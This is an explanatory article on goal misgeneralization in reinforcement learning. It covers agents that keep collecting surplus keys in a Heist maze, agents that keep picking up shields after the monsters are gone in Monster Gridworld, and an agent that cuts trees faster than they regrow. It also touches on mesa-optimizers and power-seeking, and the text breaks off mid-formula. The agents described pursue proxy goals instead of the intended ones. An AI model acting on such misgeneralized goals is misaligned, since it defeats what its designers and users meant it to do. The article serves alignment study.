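# Gridworld agents that overvalue keys, shields and other instrumental items

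## Reward, value and useful objects in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. OpenAI's introductory guide *Key Concepts in RL* cites successes in controlling simulated and real robots and in playing Go, Dota and Atari games.

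Much of what a trained agent does earns no immediate reward. An agent rewarded for opening chests, for example, must first fetch keys. In some experiments, agents kept collecting an object after it had stopped being useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in mazes with more chests than keys. When moved to mazes with more keys than chests, it kept gathering keys after it had no chests left to open. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples among monsters, which kept picking up shields after it had destroyed the monsters. In another experiment in that paper, an agent rewarded for chopping down trees chopped them faster than they grew back, usually until none were left.

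Whether it is right to say that these agents came to want keys, shields and felled trees depends on distinctions that everyday words blur, above all the one between reward and value.

### Rewards and returns

A gridworld is an environment made of squares, some of which hold walls or objects. The agent moves one square at a time. The shield experiment used a 14-by-14 grid and the tree experiment a 10-by-10 grid. The experiment with keys used a maze from a set of simple video games. The agent saw this maze as pixels, but its rules are similar to those of a gridworld. A program can generate any number of these layouts, each called a level. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels.

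Time passes in steps, and at every step the agent receives a reward, which is often zero. An episode is a run from a starting position to an end point, after which the environment resets for the next episode. The tree environment, however, never resets.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities from which the agent draws an action. In all three experiments the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in the introduction to their textbook that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. Unless the agent can observe the reward, the reward affects a trained agent only through the changes it caused in the policy during training. The agents in the key, shield and tree environments could not observe the reward.

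Designers use the reward to specify what they want an agent to achieve, and Sutton and Barto advise using it for nothing else. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they give the example of a chess program, which should be rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it were rewarded for taking pieces, it might find a way to take many and still lose the game. Langosco and colleagues followed this advice exactly by never giving a reward for keys, and Shah and colleagues did the same with shields.

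What the agent's training aims at is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Usually later rewards count for less. The designers pick a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once more for every further step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here G is the return and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Only the next reward matters when γ is 0, but as γ approaches 1 the agent has more reason to work for distant rewards. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999.

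### What a key is worth

An agent receives a reward at each step, and the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy.

Reward and value can differ widely even on a small grid. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9. Any move from one special square, A, gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the far edge of the grid. Any move from another, B, gives a reward of 5 and takes it a shorter distance. Bumping into the edge gives −1, and all other moves give 0. The value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge. The value of B is 5.3, more than its immediate reward. The square between A and B has a value of 4.4 because it is next to both, even though three of its four moves give 0 and the fourth gives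 −1.

A key is like that middle square. Suppose a chest d steps beyond the key gives a reward of 1, and nothing else in the level gives any reward, including picking up the key. An agent that picks up the key and walks straight to the chest collects the reward d steps later, so the value of standing there with the key in hand is about γ to the power d. (Sutton and Barto leave the very next reward undiscounted, as in the formula above, which makes the exponent d − 1, but the difference doesn't matter here.) With γ at 0.999, the key is worth about 0.99 if the chest is 10 steps away and about 0.90 if it is 100 steps away. With γ at 0.9, the key is worth only 0.35 when the chest is 10 steps away.

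If the level has no chest, the value of the agent's situation is zero, even when it stands on the same square with the same key in its inventory. Likewise, if one chest remains and the agent already holds a key, a second key adds no value. A key's worth is therefore the difference in value between two situations that are identical except for the key, and that difference depends on how many chests are left.

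Fetching a surplus key slightly reduces the agent's return. Suppose the last chest is 10 steps away and the spare key is 5 steps in the opposite direction. Going straight to the chest yields 0.999 to the power 10, or 0.990. Fetching the spare key first takes 20 steps and yields 0.980, about one per cent less. This mistake rarely comes up in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, because there is almost always a chest left for the key to open.

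Philosophers distinguish terminal value, more commonly called intrinsic value, from instrumental value. Something has terminal value if it is worth having "for its own sake", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes as traditional. It has instrumental value if its worth lies in "its effects on other things", as the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* puts it. For example, a bus ticket has instrumental value, which it loses once the last bus has gone.

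The word "value" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning it means expected return, and a key with a high value in that sense has, so far, only instrumental value in the philosophical sense. Sutton and Barto treat rewards as primary and values as predictions of rewards, so without rewards there would be no values. The correct value of a key therefore falls to zero when there are no chests left to open, and an agent that had learned correct values would not make a detour for it.

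### Learning with an actor and a critic

Agents have to estimate values from experience. The agents in these experiments did so with a design that has two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of the agent's current situation. In the agents that Langosco and colleagues built, the two shared most of a neural network and split only near the end.

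After each step the agent takes, training compares the critic's estimate for the old situation with the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the new situation, discounted by one step. If the second figure is higher, the step went better than the critic predicted, so training raises the estimate for the old situation and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. If the second figure is lower, training lowers the estimate and makes the action less likely. Working algorithms use the same principle but combine such comparisons over many steps.

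Early in training, the agent often wanders past the key, so the critic's estimate for the square just before it might be 0.60. Once the agent has the key and there are chests all around, the estimate might be 0.90. Stepping onto the key gives a reward of 0, so the critic's estimate of 0.60 is compared with 0 + 0.999 × 0.90, or about 0.90. The step turned out 0.30 better than predicted, so training makes the actor more likely to step onto keys, even though the key itself gave no reward.

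The reward for a chest may come dozens of steps after the choice that made it possible, so without some way of passing credit back to that choice, agents would learn slowly or not at all. As a result, even if a designer rewards only the final achievement, the intermediate steps still become attractive to the agent in themselves during training. Training makes the actor more likely to go to the key in situations that resemble those it was trained on, but the actor need not store the reason for going. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic.

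### Competent agents with the wrong goal

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later, such as more keys, fewer monsters or a different maze. The agent then has to extend what it learned to cases its training did not cover, and it may do so in a way nobody intended.

One of the simplest examples comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

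"Go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal here because it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinguishing level as one in which an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still score badly on the intended one. Examples include a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along and a maze with a few chests and many keys.

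Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but acts as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of competence using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it stopped behaving competently and got stuck near the top of the map. With its normal view and a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the partner, losing points throughout. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it lowered the score more. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while this one scored well below zero.

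The term also excludes agents that do exactly what a badly written reward asks of them. A chess program that gets points for captures and loses games to make them is pursuing the goal it was given. Langosco and colleagues tell the cases apart by the agent's score on its training reward, which is high when the unwanted behavior comes from a badly written reward and low when the agent's goal has misgeneralized. A surplus key earns nothing and takes time to collect, so the key collector's behavior is a case of goal misgeneralization.

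A key opens a chest, and an agent that ignored keys would never earn any reward. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level, by contrast, was only where the coin happened to be. Langosco and colleagues therefore set the key collector apart from their other examples, under the label "instrumental goals". Shields fit the same description. Trees fit less well, because felling a tree gives an immediate reward, and the agent neglects the role of standing trees in helping new ones grow.

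None of these terms describes the agent's internal workings. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires only that the behaviour fit the goal, not that the agent represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Classifying the key collector as a case of goal misgeneralization therefore leaves open why it takes a key that opens nothing. The key may have terminal value for the agent, which would then pursue it even if it correctly predicted that the key would open no chest. The agent may instead misjudge the key, relying on an estimate that was right on average in training, when chests were plentiful, but is wrong now. Or it may simply react to the key. Sutton and Barto compare a policy to what psychologists call stimulus–response rules, and such a rule can send the agent towards anything that looks like a key without any estimate of what the key will bring.

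An agent of any of these kinds, put in a maze with ten keys and five chests, might walk to the sixth key.

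## The agent that collected more keys than it could use

Matthew Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests in 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A few days earlier, the researcher Evan Hubinger had suggested that somebody build a "mesa-optimizer" to study. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for the options that score best on some objective. That objective may differ from the one the designers trained the system on, and nobody will notice as long as both lead to the same behaviour. Barnett wanted a minimal game in which the difference would be visible in the agent's behaviour.

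### Barnett's proposal

The agent moves through a grid with walls. When it steps onto a key, the key goes into an inventory of unlimited size. When it steps onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, and both the key and the chest disappear. Any key opens any chest. Without a key, the agent can walk over a chest but doesn't open it. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and for nothing else.

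Barnett proposed training the agent where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so that the number of keys limits the score. Chests open on contact, so an agent that always heads for another key will open them along the way and can score well without ever seeking one out. Barnett added that training episodes could be short enough that the agent almost never ran out of keys to collect. Once those keys are gone, an agent has to seek out chests to score more, and short episodes would give it little practice at that.

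For the test, Barnett would reverse the proportions, with many keys and few chests. An agent that had learned to pursue keys would spend all its time gathering them and earn no reward, a result Barnett likened to the human craving for calories. "No reward" is slightly too strong, because under Barnett's rules a key collector that happens to cross a chest will open it.

A low score could also mean that the agent was lost. To rule that out, Barnett wanted to test it in a maze much larger than any in training. If the agent navigated the maze easily and collected many keys but opened few or no chests, its low score would be due to what it pursued rather than a lack of skill.

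Finally, Barnett planned to compare the trained agent with two agents programmed by hand. One would follow the best possible policy for collecting keys, and the other would follow the best possible policy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, Barnett would conclude that it had learned the wrong objective.

Some keys lie in corridors that lead to chests, and an agent picks up any key it walks over. The hand-coded chest opener would therefore also finish many levels with spare keys, so the baseline for the trained agent's surplus is the number of keys the chest opener picks up by accident.

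### Doubts about the proposal

One commenter doubted that the test would work if the agent could see the whole maze. Training could then easily find the best policy, which the commenter took to be going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. That policy would also do well in a maze full of keys, so the test would reveal nothing. The commenter suggested showing the agent only the 5-by-5 patch of squares around it and giving it a memory of where it had been. In training, it would then do well to pick up every key it saw, provided that it always came across a chest between one key and the next. In a maze full of keys, the same rule would keep it busy with the keys in view instead of looking for chests, though the commenter still expected it to open any chest it saw on the way. The commenter wanted to see results for both the full and the narrow view.

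Vlad Mikulik, who had written with Hubinger about learned optimizers, thought the proposal was one of the best so far, but questioned whether collecting keys would be enough to show that the agent contained an optimizer if its policy was too simple. Mikulik thought people could disagree about this on philosophical grounds, and that a working demonstration would at least give them a concrete agent to disagree about.

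Barnett replied that this was the reason for the two hand-coded agents. Comparing the agent with them would show which objective best fits its behaviour, but not whether it weighs alternative plans. An agent that only followed a rule such as "step towards the nearest key" would weigh no plans and still closely resemble the key collector.

Another commenter asked why it should matter whether the agent searches internally, arguing that the danger arises whenever an agent's skills carry over to new situations but its objective does not. Mikulik had not meant to say that only optimizers mattered, and agreed that the game would be a good demonstration of a wrongly learned objective even if it produced no optimizer. The people who eventually built the game took the same view.

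### Building and training the agent

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) turned Barnett's proposal into an experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This was the first version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, which describes the experiment in almost the same words but calls the failure "goal misgeneralization". In the 2022 version, they explicitly state that the work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. Their claim is about what the agent does when the proportions change, and it does not meet Hubinger's original request.

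Koch and colleagues adapted Heist, a game from the Procgen benchmark. In the original, as the documentation page *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments* explains, the player must steal a gem from behind a network of locks. The locks come in three colours, and their keys are scattered through a maze. The team put chests in the maze instead and rewarded the agent for each chest it opened. As in Barnett's rules, the agent picks up any key it comes across, and opening a chest uses up one key.

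Heist builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which links squares one pair at a time. It skips any link that would close a loop, so there is only one route between any two squares. To collect a key at the end of a side corridor, the agent must walk in and then return the same way.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In the test mazes that ratio was reversed, but the reward stayed the same.

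The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that restrains how far each round of training can shift the policy. They set the limit at 0.2, so once an action has become 20 per cent more likely than it was before the round, PPO stops rewarding further increases. Training ran for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 for each of the 100,000 levels, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

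The network had no memory and chose each move from a single image of the game. That image contained everything needed to recognise a surplus key, because Heist in its ordinary form shows the whole maze at once, with the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner. An agent holding three keys with two chests left in the maze needed only to compare the two numbers to see that it had one key too many.

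Koch and colleagues point out that this experiment differs from their others because keys are an imperfect proxy for chests, whereas the proxy in CoinRun was perfect during training. An agent that gathered every key and stayed away from the chests would have earned nothing in training, so the trained agent must have learned something about chests too. But training could easily leave unsettled how much keys should count once the agent had enough of them.

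### What the agent did in the test

In mazes with many keys, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, even though it could use only half. In a level with ten keys and five chests, for example, such an agent collects five more keys than it can use. Detours for the extra keys delayed a reward that was already available.

The agent took detours even with a full view of the maze. This goes against the commenter, who expected a full view to lead training to the best policy. The team did not try the narrow view, so it is unknown whether it would have made the hoarding worse.

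It is less clear what the agent did about chests. In the main text, the agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest, so it may open others along the way. In the caption to the 2021 screenshots, it collects all the keys before opening any of the remaining chests. The team summarizes the policy as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". One reader of their online write-up suggested instead that the agent first collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. The reader's description and the team's summary imply different scores. In the reader's version, an agent with enough time opens every chest and loses only the time it spent on surplus keys, while in the team's version it may never open some chests. The paper does not report how many chests the agent had opened by the end of a typical test episode, which would show which version is right.

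Barnett had predicted an agent that gathers keys and earns nothing. The agent Koch and colleagues trained was less extreme, since it did open chests.

The caption's claim that the agent "more highly values collecting keys than opening chests" also goes beyond the observed behaviour, since going to keys first does not show that the agent values them more.

Occasionally the agent headed for the pictures of keys in its inventory display and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened. It already had those keys, so even an agent that cared only about owning keys would have gained nothing.

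The network's design plausibly explains this. Its first layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of the image, and a detector that responds to a key in a corridor will probably also respond to a similar picture in the corner. In training, the agent seldom held many keys at once, because there were few to find and plenty of chests to open with them. In the test, it accumulated a row of keys, and once it had collected every key in the maze, the only ones left in the image were those in the display.

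However, an agent in another of the paper's experiments also got stuck in a corner now and then. That agent had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem in a maze, and the paper mentions no inventory in that game. Some of the episodes in which the key collector lingered at the top right may have had the same unknown cause. Moving the inventory display to a different corner would have shown whether the agent followed it.

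Such episodes are also poor examples of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that keeps moving towards an unreachable picture has lost some of its competence.

### How little a detour costs

The caption notes that collecting the extra keys would lower the agent's discounted return. Even for a long detour the loss is small. Suppose that the agent already holds a key for the one remaining chest, and that a spare key lies 25 squares down a side corridor. Fetching it takes 50 steps and delays the chest by as much. With the discount factor at 0.999, the delay multiplies the reward by

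0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

so the detour costs about 5 per cent of the delayed reward.

Opening one more chest gains the agent almost a whole reward, so a detour that loses so little reward is worth making if the key has a better than roughly one in twenty chance of opening one. In the training mazes the chance was far higher, because there were two chests for every key, so it was sensible for an agent to fetch every key it could see.

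Training put only a little pressure on the order in which the agent collected keys and opened chests. In this example, the training maze has five keys and ten chests, and the test maze has ten keys and five chests. For simplicity, moving from one object to the next always takes 10 steps, and each chest gives a reward of 1. The agent can either alternate between keys and chests or collect all the keys before opening any chests. The discounted returns are as follows.

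| Strategy | Training maze (5 keys, 10 chests) | Test maze (10 keys, 5 chests) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between a key and a chest | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| Gather all the keys, then open chests | 4.62 | 4.39 |
| Loss from gathering first | 2% | 7% |

The agent opens five chests in every case. In the training maze, gathering all the keys first lowers the return by 2 per cent. Real levels vary in layout, and the return could easily differ by more than that between a lucky arrangement of keys and an unlucky one.

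The signal is even weaker for single moves. Stepping away from a chest and back loses the agent about 0.2 per cent of the chest's reward. The critic's estimates would have to be more precise than that for training to discourage the step away as soon as the agent takes it.

A lower discount factor would have penalised the 50-step detour more heavily. At 0.99, the detour reduces the value of the delayed reward by about 40 per cent. But a chest 100 steps away would then be worth only 0.37 to the agent, and it might have learned more slowly to reach distant chests. A lower factor also wouldn't have taught the agent when to stop collecting, because surplus keys would have been just as rare in training.

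### What the test scores leave open

The only quantitative evidence is a graph of the agent's average return over the course of training, in mazes with many chests and in mazes with many keys. Langosco and colleagues describe the return as much lower in the mazes with many keys. At first sight, this confirms that collecting surplus keys did serious harm.

The gap between the curves measures the agent's mistakes only if the agent could have opened the same number of chests in both kinds of maze. Each opening needs a key and a chest, so the scarcer object sets the maximum. If the team swapped the numbers, from five keys and ten chests to ten keys and five chests, the maximum was five in both. But if they kept six keys throughout and cut the chests from twelve to three, the ratios would be the same while the maximum fell from six to three, and even a flawless agent would lose half its return.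 The paper gives the ratios but not the numbers, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap is due to mistakes.

Even if the maximum was the same in both, the detours reduce the return too little to explain a large gap. In the example above, an agent that gathers all ten keys first still collects 93 per cent of the return it could have had. Delay alone would halve the return only if the agent opened every chest about 690 steps later. If the graph shows undiscounted totals, as such graphs usually do, delay doesn't lower the total at all as long as the agent eventually opens the chests.

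So if there were just as many chests to open, a much lower score would mean that the agent left chests closed. It may have run out of time while it was still gathering keys, which would support the team's account. It may also have got stuck at the inventory display, or lost its way in a maze unlike those it had trained in. The graph doesn't separate these failures. In the first, the agent is competent but has the wrong priorities, while the others are at least partly a loss of skill.

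The paper is more thorough about CoinRun. The team trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin from 0 to 10 per cent, and recorded how often each agent ran past the coin. The paper has no such series for keys and chests, and it does not report how many surplus keys the agent took, in what share of episodes it took them all, or how often the inventory distracted it. The team's published videos are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but they cannot show how common it is.

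They also left out Barnett's comparison with the two hand-coded agents, which is the most serious omission. These mazes have only one route between any two squares, so an agent on its way to a chest has to pick up every key along that route, whether it needs the key or not. When keys are twice as common as chests, that could be a lot of keys. The agent reportedly went out of its way for keys, which suggests that it took more than these, but nobody can tell how many more without a chest opener's total for the same levels. A key collector's total would have been just as useful for judging how close the agent came to ignoring chests altogether.

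The paper also omits the rule for ending an episode, which affects what the order of collection can show. If opening the last chest ended the episode, the agent could only have collected surplus keys before opening it. An agent that pursued keys and had learned this rule would have a reason to delay opening the last chest until it had collected them all. If the episode continued instead, the agent could have opened the last chest first and collected the remaining keys afterwards without reducing its return. Collecting the keys first would then be stronger evidence that it prioritized them. The later version of the game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues removes the ambiguity by ending an episode once the agent has opened as many chests as the keys and chests in the level allow, or after 128 steps.

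## The agent that went on collecting shields

Unlike the key experiment, the shield experiment compares the collector with other agents. Shah and colleagues trained agents on short and long episodes of the same game, Monster Gridworld, and then tested them all on long episodes. The agents trained on the shortest episodes picked up the most shields.

### Apples, monsters and shields

The grid is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters, all visible to the agent. An apple gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision with one gives a reward of −1 unless the agent has a shield. With a shield, the agent gets no penalty, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can hold up to ten shields, and picking them up gives no reward.

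At each step a monster has a 20 per cent chance of moving twice, so an agent that runs straight away from it loses, on average, one square of its lead every five steps. Running gains the agent some time, but only a shield gets rid of a monster.

Apples and shields "pop in and out of existence" during an episode, according to *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a discussion at a summer school on AI alignment. The limit of ten shields points the same way, since it would have no purpose if the grid never supplied more than the first five. Monsters don't return once the agent has destroyed them. (The write-up is wrong about one rule. It has monsters destroying an unshielded agent, when in fact the agent loses a point and plays on.)

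### What a shield is worth

A shield is worth at most the collisions it prevents. It can prevent more than one, because the monster it destroys could otherwise have hit the agent again. If a monster would strike every ten steps, destroying it with 20 steps left in the episode saves the agent two points, and destroying it with 190 steps left saves up to 19. The shield saves less if the agent would soon have found another one anyway. Still, early in an episode a shield is often worth more than an apple.

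Each shield destroys one monster, so the agent can never use more than five in an episode. If three monsters are left and the agent already holds three shields, a fourth is useless, even though the monsters are still chasing it. When the last monster is gone, all shields are worthless, including those in the agent's inventory, and fetching more only takes time the agent could use to collect apples. The best policy is to concentrate on shields at the start and on apples once the monsters are gone, and the agent can see from the grid when to switch.

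### Short training, long test

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. For each training length, they trained ten agents, each with a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in a training run. They dropped the best and worst agents and ran each of the other eight through 100 test episodes, for a total of 800 per training length. Dropping the extremes keeps one unusual run from distorting the average, but it also hides how much the agents varied.

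A rough calculation shows why 25-step training episodes gave the agent little chance to learn when to stop collecting shields. With five shields scattered at random on an open grid of this size, the nearest is typically four or five steps away. An agent that did nothing but fetch shields would pick up five or six in 25 steps, about one for each monster. The episode therefore ended by the time the agent had enough shields, so it had monsters around it almost throughout and hardly ever met a shield it couldn't use. At the same pace, an agent in a 100-step episode would have most of the episode left after dealing with the monsters, and would learn during that time that only apples were still worth collecting.

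In the test, the 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the others. The curves for the 100-step and 200-step agents nearly coincide. Shah and colleagues describe the order of the curves but don't quantify the gaps. They say that once the monsters were gone, the 25-step agents preferred apples to shields but still took shields at a higher rate than the agents with longer training.

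The videos on the project's website show the same difference. In the captions, Shah and colleagues write that the 25-step agent goes for shields early on and then "doesn't switch completely to collecting apples", while the 100-step agent switches almost entirely. They picked the main videos by hand, but also posted randomly selected ones.

The 200-step agents provide the baseline that the key experiment lacked. Their training episodes were as long as the test episodes, so they faced no distribution shift, and any shields they took after the last monster were mostly ones that lay in their path or that training had not quite taught them to avoid. The 25-step agents took more than that, and their short training has to account for the excess. The 100-step agents help narrow down the cause, because they coped with test episodes twice as long as their training episodes.

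The shield curve is more sensitive than the apple curve. An agent that values apples and shields equally once the monsters are gone, and always walks to the nearest item of either sort, has ten targets on the grid where an apple collector has five. Doubling the density of targets on a flat surface shortens the walk to the nearest by a factor of about 1.4, so this agent picks up about 1.4 times as many items. Half of them are apples, so it collects only about 30 per cent fewer apples than the apple collector. Its shield count, however, rises from a few picked up by accident to as many as its apples, at least until it holds ten shields and has no room for more. A modest gap between the apple curves is therefore compatible with a large change in what the agent goes after.

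### A range of goals that fit the training

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to the many goals that would have led the agent to do well in training. While monsters are around, an agent that puts a high weight on shields will do well, whatever its reason for valuing them. The intended goal is to collect apples and use shields only for protection. In their example of a fully misgeneralized goal, shields are as important as apples in their own right. The 25-step agents behaved as if their goal were somewhere between these two.

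The range can be written as a formula. Suppose an agent acts as if it were trying to maximise

apples − collisions + w × shields

where w is the extra weight it gives to a shield beyond the collisions it prevents. The intended goal has w = 0, and the fully misgeneralized one has w = 1. Suppose also that the agent always picks the item that gives the most points per step of walking, and that during the chase a shield prevents two collisions. A shield then counts for 2 + w points during the chase and for w points afterwards, against 1 for an apple. The table gives the greatest distance at which the agent would still choose a shield, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest apple.

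| Weight w | During the chase | After the last monster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as far | never |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times as far | half as far |
| 1 | 3 times as far | equally far |

During the chase, agents with weights of 0 and 1 choose differently only when the nearest shield is between two and three times as far away as the nearest apple. Otherwise they act the same way and earn the same reward, so the reward does little to distinguish them during training. After the last monster, they differ whenever a shield is closer than an apple. An agent with a weight of 0.5 mostly goes for apples but takes nearby shields, much as the 25-step agents did.

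*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes this idea more precise. It divides the possible states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in the visited states were the best available. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, reaching the coin and reaching the end both belong to the set.

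Monster Gridworld fits this definition only loosely. If training included even one state with a shield two and a half times as far away as the nearest apple, the weights 0 and 1 would lead to different actions there, so they could not both be in the set. But an agent that gets a few such choices slightly wrong loses very little reward, and training may never correct it. Visited and unvisited states are not cleanly separated either. Some 25-step agents probably destroyed all five monsters with a few steps left, so they may have encountered the situation in which shields are useless, but too rarely to learn much from it.

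Several goals fit the training, and they differ in more than how much the agent values shields for their own sake. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* includes collecting shields only while there are monsters, and collecting exactly five shields before turning to apples. The five-shield goal would also pass the 200-step test, because every episode starts with five monsters. It would fail only if there were more or fewer monsters. According to the write-up, the agent adopted the simplest listed goal that works in training, which is to collect both shields and apples. This overstates the result, since an agent that simply collected both would not have preferred apples once the monsters were gone.

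The "somewhere between" result is an average over eight agents and hundreds of episodes, and several patterns could produce it. Every agent might take a moderate interest in shields in every level. Some agents might have learned the intended goal and others the fully misgeneralized one. Or a single agent might hunt shields in some levels and ignore them in others. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* reports behavior like this last pattern: agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain which goal they chose. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice. Separate curves for each seed and a count of surplus shields for each episode would show which pattern produced the average in Monster Gridworld.

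The weight w, besides, only summarises choices. An agent that wrongly expected shields to go on preventing collisions could make the same ones.

### A change the agent brings about itself

Koch and colleagues had to build different mazes to test the key collector, but Shah and colleagues changed nothing on the grid. A test episode in Monster Gridworld starts with the same numbers of monsters, shields and apples as a training episode, and for the first 25 steps the situation is familiar to an agent trained on 25-step episodes. The unfamiliar situation is a grid without monsters, which the agent creates by destroying them.

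Shah and colleagues point out that an agent moving at random would usually still have monsters on the grid after 200 steps, because it would seldom have a shield when it needed one. The shift therefore depends on the agent's skill. The better an agent is at finding shields and letting monsters run into them, the sooner shields become useless to it. The shift also depends on the longer episode, since an agent stopped after 25 steps would rarely reach that point.

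Testing a 25-step agent on new levels can therefore miss the problem. Even across thousands of new levels, the agent would look nearly faultless if each trial stopped after 25 steps, because new levels change the layout and the problem depends on the length of the trial.

Running an agent for longer than its training episodes does no harm by itself. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes experiments with a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, trained on episodes of at most 300 steps and evaluated on runs of up to a million. The agents did well if the training algorithm added the critic's estimate of the return still to come at step 300, instead of assuming that nothing more would happen. They clearly outperformed agents trained without this correction.

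The same correction probably would not have stopped the agents from collecting too many shields. A hopper that keeps its balance is in much the same position at step 100,000 as at step 100, so what it learned in the first 300 steps still applies. In Monster Gridworld, step 100 looks quite different from step 10. The critic would have to estimate what follows step 25 from situations the agent had trained on, and almost all of those had monsters in them.

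Designers still have good reasons to train on short episodes, and Shah and colleagues say they did so to speed up learning. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a study of web-browsing agents, found problems with both short and long limits. Agents trained with a low limit on interactions often stopped too early in the evaluation, although they had plenty of steps left. A limit of 20 slowed learning, because it was harder to work out which of many actions had led to success. The researchers therefore lengthened the interactions as training went on. A similar schedule in Monster Gridworld would have given the agents some practice without monsters, but nobody has reported trying it there.

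The change in behaviour happens somewhere between 25 and 100 steps, but none of the three training lengths falls between those two. Agents trained on 40 or 60 steps would show how much time without monsters an agent needs before it stops taking surplus shields. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines how far one can predict such behaviour from the training alone, as does much of the later work on varied training.

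In the tree experiment the agent also changes its own surroundings, but training never stops, so it can still learn from the consequences.

### How much adjusting the result took

On the AI Alignment Forum, Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the paper's results had needed much "coaxing". Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He said that with Monster Gridworld, the team set out to show that agents would go on collecting shields over longer periods because shields had been so important in training. It had to adjust the environment "quite a bit" to get relatively clean results.

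In one early version, the agent ignored the shields and ran around the grid to avoid the monsters. The team solved this by making the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, the agent seemed to wander somewhat randomly instead of planning its routes. Shah suspected that the apples and shields were packed so densely that planning brought little benefit, in which case the team had probably reduced their number or enlarged the grid.

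The experiment could not have tested anything without both adjustments. An agent that survives by dodging monsters has no use for shields, and because it leaves the monsters alive, it would never reach a grid without them, even in a longer episode. An agent that wanders at random picks up surplus shields by accident, not by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

The history weakens the result as evidence of how often agents go wrong in this way. Shah and colleagues say in the paper that they designed such examples deliberately. The early versions suggest that the behaviour depends on fairly specific conditions, since it didn't appear at all when the monsters were slightly slower. Another commenter concluded that failures of this kind require unusual circumstances and are not the default. Shah agreed about the systems of the time, but did not expect this to stay true of more general and more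 competent ones. Monster Gridworld provides no evidence for or against that forecast.

The size of the effect also depends partly on how the environment is adjusted. A team looking for a clean result will choose a grid where 25 steps leave little time without monsters, and the short-trained agents will do about as badly there as they can. On a smaller grid, or with three monsters, they might have learned to stop collecting shields.

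The adjustments to the environment cannot explain why the agents behaved differently. All of them, whatever their training length, faced the same fast monsters and sparse shields in the test, and the 100-step agents turned to apples when the monsters were gone. If the adjusted environment had made shields hard to resist, the agents with longer training would have kept collecting them too.

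## The agent that cut trees faster than they grew back

In the third environment, Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and no monsters or shields. The agent got a reward of 1 for each tree it cut down. A cut tree disappears, and new trees grow on random empty squares, faster when more trees are standing. The agent sees the whole grid and never stops learning. The grid is never reset, so the trees the agent cuts now affect how many it will have later.

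The best policy is to cut less when trees are scarce, which keeps regrowth fast. The agent eventually learned to cut sustainably, but first it cleared most of its grids completely and went a long time with almost no reward.

### How the trees grow back

While fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance of a new one growing in any step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))
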